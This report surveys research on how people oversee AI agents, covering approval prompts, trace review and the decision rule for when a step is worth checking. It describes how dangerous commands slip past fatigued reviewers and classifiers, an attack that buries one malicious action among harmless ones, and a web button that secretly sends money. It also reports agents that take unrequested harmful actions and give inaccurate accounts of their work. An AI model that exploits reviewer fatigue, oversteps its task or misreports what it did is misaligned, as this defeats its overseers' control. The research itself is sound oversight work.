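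As the backlog of untested hypotheses grows, choosing the right ones to test matters more, but the choice is hard to check. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 of its 100 hypotheses a year, and an agent ranks them. If 12 of the top 20 turn out to be right, the ranking looks good, but the other 80 might have been right just as often. Testing a few low-ranked hypotheses chosen at random would give some evidence of whether the ranking works, but would use experiments on ideas that look unpromising. Scientists in the survey also reported a tendency toward safer questions. Judging an agent only by its share of successful experiments would encourage this, since safe hypotheses are more likely to succeed.

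### Choices that nobody can repeat

A reader who doubts the averages in the air-filter report can recalculate them, but some research decisions can't be checked this way. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) divides work in fundamental physics into four stages: collecting data, summarising them, modelling them statistically and drawing conclusions. It calls the first stage "largely irreversible", because no later analysis can recover information that the detector didn't capture.

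The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces 40 million proton collisions a second. A system called a trigger selects the interesting ones within microseconds, using only partly reconstructed information, and physicists are increasingly exploring machine learning for this job. If the trigger discards the collisions that contain a new particle, physicists can't find it in the stored data.

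One safeguard is to keep a random sample of all collisions, including those the trigger would discard. This reveals mistakes about common events but is a weak check on rare ones. Suppose one collision in ten billion produces the new particle, and the random sample keeps one collision in 100,000. The collider would produce the particle about every four minutes, but the sample would include one about every 290 days of running.

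Physicists can test much of the system before collecting any data. They simulate collisions containing a particle with properties they chose, then check whether the trigger and the analysis find it. Because they know the right answer, they can check this part of an open-ended search with an ordinary test. But the result depends on the simulation. Grosso and colleagues warn that a model that generates simulated detector signals can produce convincing individual examples but get the overall statistics wrong, which could create a false discovery or hide a real one. Inspecting the examples one at a time wouldn't reveal this error.

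The same problem arises outside physics when an agent designs a survey. Analysts can rerun the statistics, but they can't go back to last spring and ask 2,000 people a question the agent left out. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the questionnaire before it goes out. In a literature report, the agent can take an equivalent precaution with little effort by saving every search result and its reason for rejecting each study. A later reader can then reconsider those decisions even if a web page has changed.

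### What a proof leaves open

Mathematics has the best checks of any research field. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. A version in the proof-checking language Lean existed the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October. Checking such a proof by hand could have taken specialists months.

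Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to decide whether the result is important, whose earlier ideas it uses and what they can learn from it. Local smoothing was easy to recognise as important because people had worked on it for 35 years and it implies other central conjectures about waves and geometry. A new theorem that an agent both proposes and proves has no such history. Credit is already disputed, and Hall mentions accusations that AI companies' proofs have scooped academics.

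The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. Even if every proof were correct, someone would still have to decide which papers deserve attention.

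The committee still allows authors and reviewers to use AI. Its experimental rules limit each author to five papers, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. The limit reduces the number of papers to judge, and publishing names gives authors a reason to submit only work they are willing to defend. The video is the most direct test of understanding, but it is a weak one because an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. Unexpected questions from another expert would be harder to prepare for, but they would take up both people's time.

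## How well do people catch an agent's mistakes?

When neither a program nor an AI judge can settle whether a step is right, a person usually approves the step in advance, reads the trace or reviews the finished work. In recent experiments, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw and accepted nearly half of an agent's wrong answers. Better displays can save reviewers time, but there is little evidence yet that they help people catch more mistakes.

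### One dangerous command among the approval prompts

An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse one step before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how 1,053 professional testers responded to such prompts. A research vendor hired them for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

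Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, the AI judge that replaces approval prompts in the company's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The numbers break down like this:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

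The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. They refused fewer possibly because some commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful. Adding a person's check to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse as their sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Part of the drop may come from which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts in the same time.

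These percentages may not apply to people at their own jobs. The testers had no project to lose, and they knew less about what belonged in the environment than engineers know about their company's systems. Someone guarding a real customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are harder to spot. The classifier's 89% also applies only to these commands. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%.

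### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one prompt in a thousand asked for something harmful. A stronger sign is that many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in Python or another language, so they allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

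Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it can't show which mode is safer overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Users also choose their own mode, and may choose differently for risky work. The experiment with testers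 doesn't have these problems, so it is better evidence that people miss dangerous commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both results.

Developers' own accounts support this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The 73% of respondents who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely than the rest to approve actions without close review, even after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers in safety-critical work reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. These are self-reports, and people may not remember accurately what they approved.

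*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in setup.py to run. These counts don't show how often approval fails, because people write reports when something has gone wrong.

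### Reading the trace after the work is done

A person who reviews a finished task doesn't have to answer prompts, but has much more to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a system of five agents had to name the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, which might be longer than it takes to look up the answer.

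*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web for its user and records its steps as text and screenshots.

In an exploratory study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them found the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington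 state, which affects the price, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

A participant who ordered food read the agent's account of its work in the log, which listed three items in the cart. The participant believed it without looking at the cart, which held only two.

The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist stated what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between the displays, so the checklist may have had easier ones. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain why the flowchart did worst.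 A flowchart shows that the agent visited the right website and compared prices, but not that it read the wrong price.

For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
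|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display, compared with 35 with the ordinary one, but they didn't catch any more errors. The reported averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display and accepted the other 11. Accuracy rose because two people rejected a correct answer with the ordinary display and nobody did with the new one.

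With so few people, the study can't rule out a real improvement, and even the time saving could be due to chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure may not check again or ask a colleague. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements raised confidence. They prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have made the difference between the two displays smaller than it would be in everyday use, when few people would do the task again.

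Even a reviewer who knows the right answer can miss a mistake. At a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the permitted range and passed. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the error only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the result.

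Experts who work alongside agents also catch only some of the agents' errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person and a team of AI agents through three real experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the lower-ranking agents introduced. Other agents may have corrected some errors before the person could see them, so the person might have found more as the only checker. The agents also corrected the person. In one experiment, the person said the team had collected no data yet, and the lead agent pointed to the files on the disk.

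### Why attention and skill decline

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch for rare failures. But operators stay skilled and informed by doing the routine work, so the more a system does by itself, the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents have the same effect. They describe several causes, which need different remedies.

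Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval prompts accumulate. If 99 prompts in 100 are harmless, a reviewer who approves them all without reading is right 99% of the time and finishes sooner. With each harmless prompt, the reviewer learns to see reading as a waste of time. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation, and breaks or fewer prompts might help.

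Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect a rested reviewer on the first prompt of the day, which may be part of why Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on. A related bias, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Everyone who reviews an agent's report sees the agent's answer first, so they are exposed to anchoring however rested they are.

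Loss of skill takes longer. An accountant who lets an agent reconcile the books for two years gets less practice at spotting odd entries, and a trainee who starts with the agent may never learn to spot them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who supervised coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble finding even simple faults. A company may not discover the loss until the agent fails and nobody can take over.

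Decades of research on other automated systems provide evidence of automation bias and declining vigilance, but few long-term studies have measured these effects in people who supervise AI agents. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak evidence of whether an engineer will notice a bad payment in two years.

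Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, which requires keeping track of what has already happened. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't adapt. In the exploratory study of Magentic-UI, several participants expected to learn over time where the agent tends to go wrong and to focus their checks there.

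A more reliable agent can be harder to supervise and still do less damage. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and its reviewer catches half, so 50 get through. A better agent makes only 10 mistakes in the same number of steps, but the reviewer has grown so used to correct work that she catches only 5% of them. On average, 9.5 mistakes now get through. The drop comes from the better agent, since the reviewer catches a much smaller share than before. If the company still assumes she catches half, it will expect 5 mistakes to get through instead of 9.5, and it may give the agent riskier work than it should.

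Careless approval can also affect the agent, because developers may train and evaluate agents partly on whether users accept their work. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe this risk but don't measure it.

### Showing the action instead of the agent's description

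The participant who trusted the log of the food order would have done better to check the cart. Approval prompts likewise shouldn't rely on the agent's description, especially when an outsider has tampered with what the agent reads. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents a prompt for web-browsing agents that meets this requirement.

In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The only button on the page is labelled "Save draft", but pressing it sends 5,000 to an attacker's account. An ordinary prompt takes its wording from the button and asks the user to approve saving a draft. With the action card, the process goes like this:

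1. Before the agent presses the button, ordinary code reads the form behind it and finds a transfer, a recipient and an amount.
2. The code compares these details with the user's request. The user never named this recipient or amount, so the card marks the action as high risk.
3. The browser shows the card outside the web page, where the page can't change or hide it. The most prominent button is Deny.
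4. If the user approves, the code compares the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser, and cancels it if either has changed.

In tests of five models on 24 scenarios, the 13 attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without any prompt, 72% with an ordinary prompt and 0% with the card. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without a prompt.

However, the researchers simulated the user with fixed rules instead of testing real people. With the ordinary prompt, the simulated user approved any action whose description sounded harmless. With the card, it refused any action marked as high risk. A user who always refuses flagged actions is in effect a policy gate, so the 0% shows that the software described and flagged these attacks correctly, but not that people would read the warning.

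In Anthropic's experiment, the prompts displayed the dangerous command itself, with no misleading description, and 86% of the testers still approved it. An accurate prompt is necessary, because even a careful reader can't detect a false description from the description alone, but it isn't enough. A card that reads "transfer 5,000 to an account you have not mentioned" may still work better than a raw command, since it states the effect in words the user understands. Irshad and colleagues plan a study with people to measure this. Their card also required approval about 0.94 times per legitimate task, almost as often as the ordinary prompt. Actions that match the user's request need only a single tap to confirm, which might reduce the effort but could also become a habit.

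### Asking for evidence that a reviewer can use

An agent's report often leaves out what a reviewer needs. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested whether a clearer assignment would help. Coding agents did ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines. Some got a request like one a colleague might write, while others got a contract that also stated which files they could change, which tests to run, and what evidence to return.

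With a contract, 93% of the reports listed the changed files with reasons, up from 7% without one, and 80% stated known limitations, up from none. Agents listed remaining risks only when a stricter version of the contract required it, and then all of them did. Reviewers rated the evidence in the reports with a contract as more sufficient in 22 of 30 matched pairs and as less sufficient in none. Runs with a contract used 13% more tokens, the units of text that determine a model's running cost, and took 38% more time.

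The experiment can't show that contracts help anyone catch mistakes in code, because all 64 runs passed their hidden tests and there were no mistakes to catch. The reviewers were also not people but AI models from the same family as the agents. Two of the three did notice an error in one report, which said that four tests had been failing when only two had. With a contract, the average report was twice as long, which is a drawback for human readers. The extra sections are useful if they direct the reader to something checkable, such as a test that the agent couldn't run, but the known limitations won't include a mistake the agent hasn't detected.

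Participants in the studies of Magentic-UI also wanted to know which sources the agent had skipped, what it had looked for without finding, and which assumptions it had made. For the aquarium task, the note "I could not find the child price and estimated it" would have been more useful than a full list of web pages. The display has to distinguish a requirement that the agent failed to confirm from one that the evidence contradicts, because an unconfirmed requirement may only need another search.

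An expert can sometimes check one plot instead of reading a long trace. The lead researcher in the fruit fly laboratory plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over time. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something went wrong before the agent's main analysis. He can see this in seconds without reading any code. But the plot can still look right if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when one programming language counts from zero and another from one. Choosing such a check takes knowledge of the subject, and errors that don't show up in the plot need a separate test.

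### Plans get more scrutiny than single steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Plans are easier to judge in some ways, because they concern what users want, which users know better than shell commands, and because they arrive before the agent has done any work. In the billing example, a manager who read "refund all current customers on the list" could immediately object that some of the affected customers had left.

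However, users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want more detail, not because they caught a mistake. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty or how many faulty plans users approved. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but nobody has run an equivalent of the 1,053-tester experiment with a serious fault planted in a plan.

A good plan is also weak evidence that the agent will carry it out well. Developers in research cited by Mitchell and colleagues treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. In the fruit fly analysis, the plan was sound but the agent skipped a step. The manager who reads the billing plan can't see that 40 customers on the list have a flat fee and are owed nothing. Reviewing the plan is therefore most useful for catching misunderstandings of the request, while catching execution errors requires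 a test, a read-back check or a look at the result.

People may also read more closely when rejecting work is a normal part of their job. The maintainers in METR's study would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer also stopped a harmful code contribution that an AI agent had made during AISI's testing in July 2026.

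### Testing the reviewers

A company can measure its own reviewers the way Anthropic measured the testers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and recording how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who starts to miss them may need a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors also give reviewers more reason to stay alert, because there is something to find from time to time.

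Planted errors give only a rough measure of a reviewer's catch rate unless there are many of them. A reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 has a measured rate of 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Software can also record how long each review takes. If review times fall while approvals stay constant, or if complex changes take no longer than simple ones, the reviewer has probably stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people will adjust to whatever the company measures. For example, a reviewer judged by time spent can leave the window open without reading.

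Other proposals address the biases more directly. A reviewer can write down her own estimate of a refund before she sees the agent's figure, which prevents anchoring but takes time. She can do part of the work without AI every month to keep her skills. The agent can finish a logical unit of work before asking for review, so that she judges one meaningful change instead of twenty fragments. The review can also go to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. Research on earlier systems supports some of these measures, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test them with agents. They also note that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

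Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistakes somebody thought to plant. A reviewer who learns that each batch contains exactly one planted error may also stop looking once she has found it.

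## When should a person be asked, and which decisions should stay with people?

Asking a person about a step makes sense only if the answer could change what the agent does and the person can tell a wrong step from a right one. For most steps, the choice can be made by weighing the likelihood and harm of an error against the burden of asking, and often it is better not to ask. A few decisions should stay with people however good the checks become, because they concern the agent's goals, the risks it imposes on others, its authority, and who is responsible for harm.

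### When a check can change the decision

Suppose an agent remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. It can mail a routine document there without asking, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. The memory is equally reliable in both cases, but a wrong address would have worse consequences in the second. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this example and derives a rule for when an agent should recheck what it remembers. The same mathematics applies to any step that may be right or wrong.

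The rule uses five numbers. The step is wrong with probability p, and running a wrong step causes a loss L. Holding the step back causes a loss K. A checker gives the right verdict with probability r, whether the step is right or wrong, and each check costs c. Without a check, running the step loses pL on average and holding it back loses K, so the agent should run it if L is below K/p.

Take p = 5%, r = 90% and K = €10, and imagine 1,000 such steps:

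1. 50 of the steps are wrong and 950 are right.
2. The checker passes 855 right steps and 5 wrong ones. A step that passes therefore has a 5/860 chance of being wrong, or 0.58%.
3. It flags 45 wrong steps and 95 right ones. A flagged step has a 45/140 chance of being wrong, or 32%.
4. If L is €200, an agent that follows these verdicts loses €1,000 on the 5 wrong steps it runs and €1,400 on the 140 steps it holds back. That is €2.40 per step.

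Without the check, each step would cost €10 on average at this loss, whether the agent ran it or not. The check is therefore worth up to €7.60 per step. At other losses it is worth less:

| Loss if a wrong step runs | Best choice without a check | After a pass | After a flag | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | Run | Run | Run | €0 |
| €100 | Run | Run | Hold back | €3.10 |
| €200 | Either | Run | Hold back | €7.60 |
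| €1,000 | Hold back | Run | Hold back | €3.60 |
| €5,000 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | €0 |

If an error would cost €20, the agent should go ahead even when the check flags the step. A flagged step has a 32% chance of being wrong, so going ahead would lose €6.43 on average, which is less than the €10 cost of holding it back (K). If an error would cost €5,000, the agent should hold the step back even when it passes, because going ahead would still lose €29 on average. The check can change the decision only when an error would cost between about €31 and €1,720. These limits are K divided by the chance of error after a flag and after a pass, respectively.

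The price of the check, c, narrows this range. If c is €3, the check pays for itself only when L is between about €98 and €1,120. If c is more than €7.60, the check never pays for itself.

Above the upper limit, the step should not run unless the company has a better check. Only a perfect checker would remove the limit, but one that is right 99% of the time would raise it from €1,720 to about €18,800. Requiring two checkers, each right 90% of the time, to pass the step would raise it to €15,400, but only if their mistakes are independent.

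Wang and colleagues tested a gate built on this rule in a simulated environment, with 500 cases at each of three levels of loss. The gate checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones, and it let no harmful action through at the highest level. A version that did not use the loss checked 15.8% of cases at every level and let harmful actions through in 64.2% of the high-loss cases. But the gate's protection depends on the value someone enters for L. At the medium level, both versions let harmful actions through in 64.2% of cases, presumably because L was too low there to justify more checks or refusals.

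The rule also depends on p. The gate carried out harmful actions in 65.8% of test cases when it used the confidence recorded in each memory without adjustment, and in none when it used estimates fitted to past errors. A company that has never recorded how often its agent gets a given kind of step wrong can't apply the rule with much confidence.

### Checkers that mostly miss errors

A reviewer who approves almost everything rarely blocks a correct step but misses many wrong ones. Suppose a checker raises no false alarms and catches a share d of the wrong steps. The largest loss at which a passed step is still worth running is then

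K(1 − pd) / (p(1 − d))

With no check, d is zero and the limit is K/p, or €200 in the example. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the testers caught 13.6%, the AI judge caught 89%, and the two together caught 89.6%. In the example, the testers' catch rate would raise the limit to about €230, the judge's rate to about €1,740, and the combined rate to about €1,840.

When a reviewer with the testers' catch rate approves a step, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to about 4.3%. Any check is most useful when a wrong step would lose €200. At that loss, the reviewer's check is worth €1.29 per step, compared with €8.46 for the judge. €1.29 pays for about two and a half minutes of a clerk's time at €30 an hour. Even a reviewer who caught half the errors would raise the limit only to €390.

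These figures overstate how well both checkers perform because they leave out false alarms, though people guarding their own systems might catch more than the testers did. Either way, adding a person helps only if that person can detect the error. The buyer who agreed by phone to withhold payment for a broken machine would stop that payment almost every time, while an accounts clerk who had only the invoice and order would approve it. A company should therefore choose reviewers for what they know about the step, which may matter more than their seniority.

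### A limited supply of attention

Each approval prompt can also make the reviewer less attentive to later ones. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps a day, one of them dangerous. A program sends a reviewer the 20 riskiest-looking steps, which include the dangerous one on 60% of days. If she catches 80% of the dangerous steps she sees when she has only 20 prompts, she will stop the dangerous step on 48% of days. If the program instead sends her all 200 steps and her catch rate falls to 10%, she will stop it on 10% of days.

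*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this trade-off. A guard scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. If her limit is 25 reviews, for example, her chance of catching a dangerous action is 60% at the 45th.

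| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer too few actions lets the guard's mistakes through, and sending too many tires her. Turan points out that the result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The percentages also come from 125 actions chosen to be hard, of which 83 needed approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, the safest share to send for review would probably be much lower than 64%.

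The simulation starts with a perfect reviewer, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If a company's reviewers resemble the testers, fewer prompts alone will not make their approval reliable.

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer could handle 25 reviews. With a guard that sent her 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent her 26%, the attack didn't succeed at all until there were about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeded equally often against both guards, so sending fewer routine actions for review delays such an attack but doesn't stop it.

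Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic, and strict about compliance. Agreement among the roles was moderate, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.52. The cautious role called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. These results show how much tolerance for risk can change the labels, but not how much human reviewers would disagree, because an AI played all three roles. A company that lets each reviewer decide what is risky will get different decisions depending on who is on duty.

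In the decision rule, c should therefore include both the reviewer's time and the errors she will miss later because she answered this prompt. Even for a prompt that takes five seconds, c can be high if it is the three-hundredth of the day.

### What oversight costs the company and everyone else

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* sets two cost conditions for handing a task to an agent. The agent must do the task for less than a person's wage, and a person must be able to verify the result for less than the verification budget, the most that anyone will pay for safety on that task. The paper models the cost of verifying as

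wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time until the result is known, which ranges from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment. A longer delay raises the cost of verification even if the reviewer does nothing while waiting, because she remains answerable for any undiscovered error. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some results without waiting for them. An expert with three times the experience costs a third less per verification at twice the wage, but a third more at four times the wage. The model assumes this formula rather than estimating it from data, so it is better for comparing tasks than for setting a budget.

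Some tasks meet the first condition but not the second, and a company may still automate them because other people bear part of the risk. Suppose a wrong step costs €200, of which the company pays €20 and its customers pay €180. If p, r and K are the same as before and the company pays K, then L is only €20 for the company. That is below €31, so the check would cost the company more than it saves it, even though it would save the company and its customers a combined €7.60 per step.

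If the company had to pay for the whole €200, it would want the check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* therefore recommends liability rules that make companies bear such losses, and predicts a market for insuring the results of agents' work. But liability and insurance work only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the agent, which bystanders often can't do.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the cost of oversight over a whole case, such as one purchase from order to payment:

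aT + (h − a)E + λW

*T* is the average number of decisions in a case, and *E* is the number that go to a person. Each decision by the agent costs *a*, and each decision by a person costs *h*. *W* is the number of wrong decisions the agent makes by itself, each of which causes a loss of *λ*. Sending more decisions to people raises the cost of human decisions, *hE*, and lowers the loss from the agent's errors, *λW*.

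They applied this approach to the records of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company. Their gate calls a person when a situation is rare, when its next step is hard to predict, or when a lot of money is at stake. At one setting, 72.2% of steps needed no person, but only 49.6% of cases were completed without one. At a stricter setting, the shares fell to 53.3% of steps and 7.1% of cases. A company that counts only steps will therefore underestimate how many of its cases need a person.

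Pal and Bhattacharya also ran a simple simulated agent on later purchases. Loosening the gate reduced the decisions sent to people from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, but the share of cases without a wrong step by the agent fell from 55.6% to 45.2%. If a person's decision costs €3 and the agent's costs €0.10 (both invented figures), the looser gate saves about €3.25 per case. But about 10 more cases in 100 then contain a wrong step, so the company saves money overall only if each of those additional cases costs it less than about €31.

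A modern agent would probably do better than the simulated one, which always chose the most common next step and was marked wrong whenever it departed from the historical record. The test also counted every human decision as correct, which makes the stricter gate look safer than it would be with tired reviewers.

In the same test, 33 recurring situations made up only 13.4% of the decisions but occurred in 69.1% of the cases. Most of them involved creating orders and recording goods and invoices. A company that wants fewer interruptions could start by building reliable automatic checks for situations like these.

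### Three steps of the billing task

To oversee a step, a company can let it run whenever the automatic checks pass, have a person read a random sample, have a person approve the plan beforehand, require a person's approval for each step, or forbid the step. Overseeing the billing agent from the earlier example requires all five. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Chance it is wrong | Loss if it runs wrong | Cost of not taking it |
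|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the agent's plan for "put things right" | 30% | €2,000 | €1,000 |
| Pay one refund | 5% | €36.67 | €10 |
| Send one individually written email | 1% | €5,000 | €10 |

Having the manager review the plan is clearly the right choice here. The agent may have misread the request, for example by leaving out former customers. The manager knows what she meant, so suppose she judges the plan correctly 95% of the time. Her review takes a few minutes and is worth €250 even if every rejection ends the task. In practice she can also say what is wrong, so a rejection leads to a short revision instead of costing €1,000, and the review is worth more than €500.

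The €36.67 loss on a refund is barely above the lower limit of €31. Even a clerk who was right 90% of the time would save only about 25 cents per refund, which pays for half a minute of her time. Each refund should therefore go out automatically if its amount and account match the list.

The list needs a different check, because one mistake can affect many refunds. If 40 of the 412 customers pay a flat fee, the company loses about €1,470. A clerk who checks the contracts of 30 randomly chosen customers has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 40. At two minutes per customer, this costs €30. If the list has a 30% chance of containing a group like this, the check prevents an average loss of about €420, provided the clerk recognises a flat-fee contract and the company corrects the list before paying.

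A careless promise can't be taken back once an email is sent. With these figures, the agent should not send an individually written email unchecked, because the expected loss is €50 (1% of €5,000), five times the cost of not sending it. If a reviewer who is right 90% of the time checks each email, the ones she approves are worth sending. Her check is worth €3.92 per email and takes about €1 of her time.

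But she would have to read 412 emails, which takes almost 14 hours. If her accuracy falls to 70%, the upper limit drops from €8,920 to €2,320, below the €5,000 at stake, so even an email she has approved should not go out. The company should therefore not let the agent write to each customer individually. Instead, one person can carefully approve a standard text, and a program can fill in the names and amounts.

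### Decisions that better checking doesn't settle

**Setting goals.** Someone has to choose the values of L and K before anyone can apply the rule. If the company decides that leaving an overcharged customer unpaid is as bad as losing €100, rather than €10, both limits rise tenfold, and a check that was worthwhile at €200 no longer is. No test can show which figure is right, and an agent that could set its own L could justify skipping any check. Wang and colleagues note that these values determine whose costs count, and recommend that people document and audit them.

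**Accepting risk for others.** The manager can accept the risk of losing €36.67 on a refund because it is the company's money. But she can't decide for her customers to accept the risk that the agent will publish their bank details. A better check might lower that risk from 1% to 0.1%, but whether the company may take the remaining risk depends on what the customers have agreed to and what the law allows.

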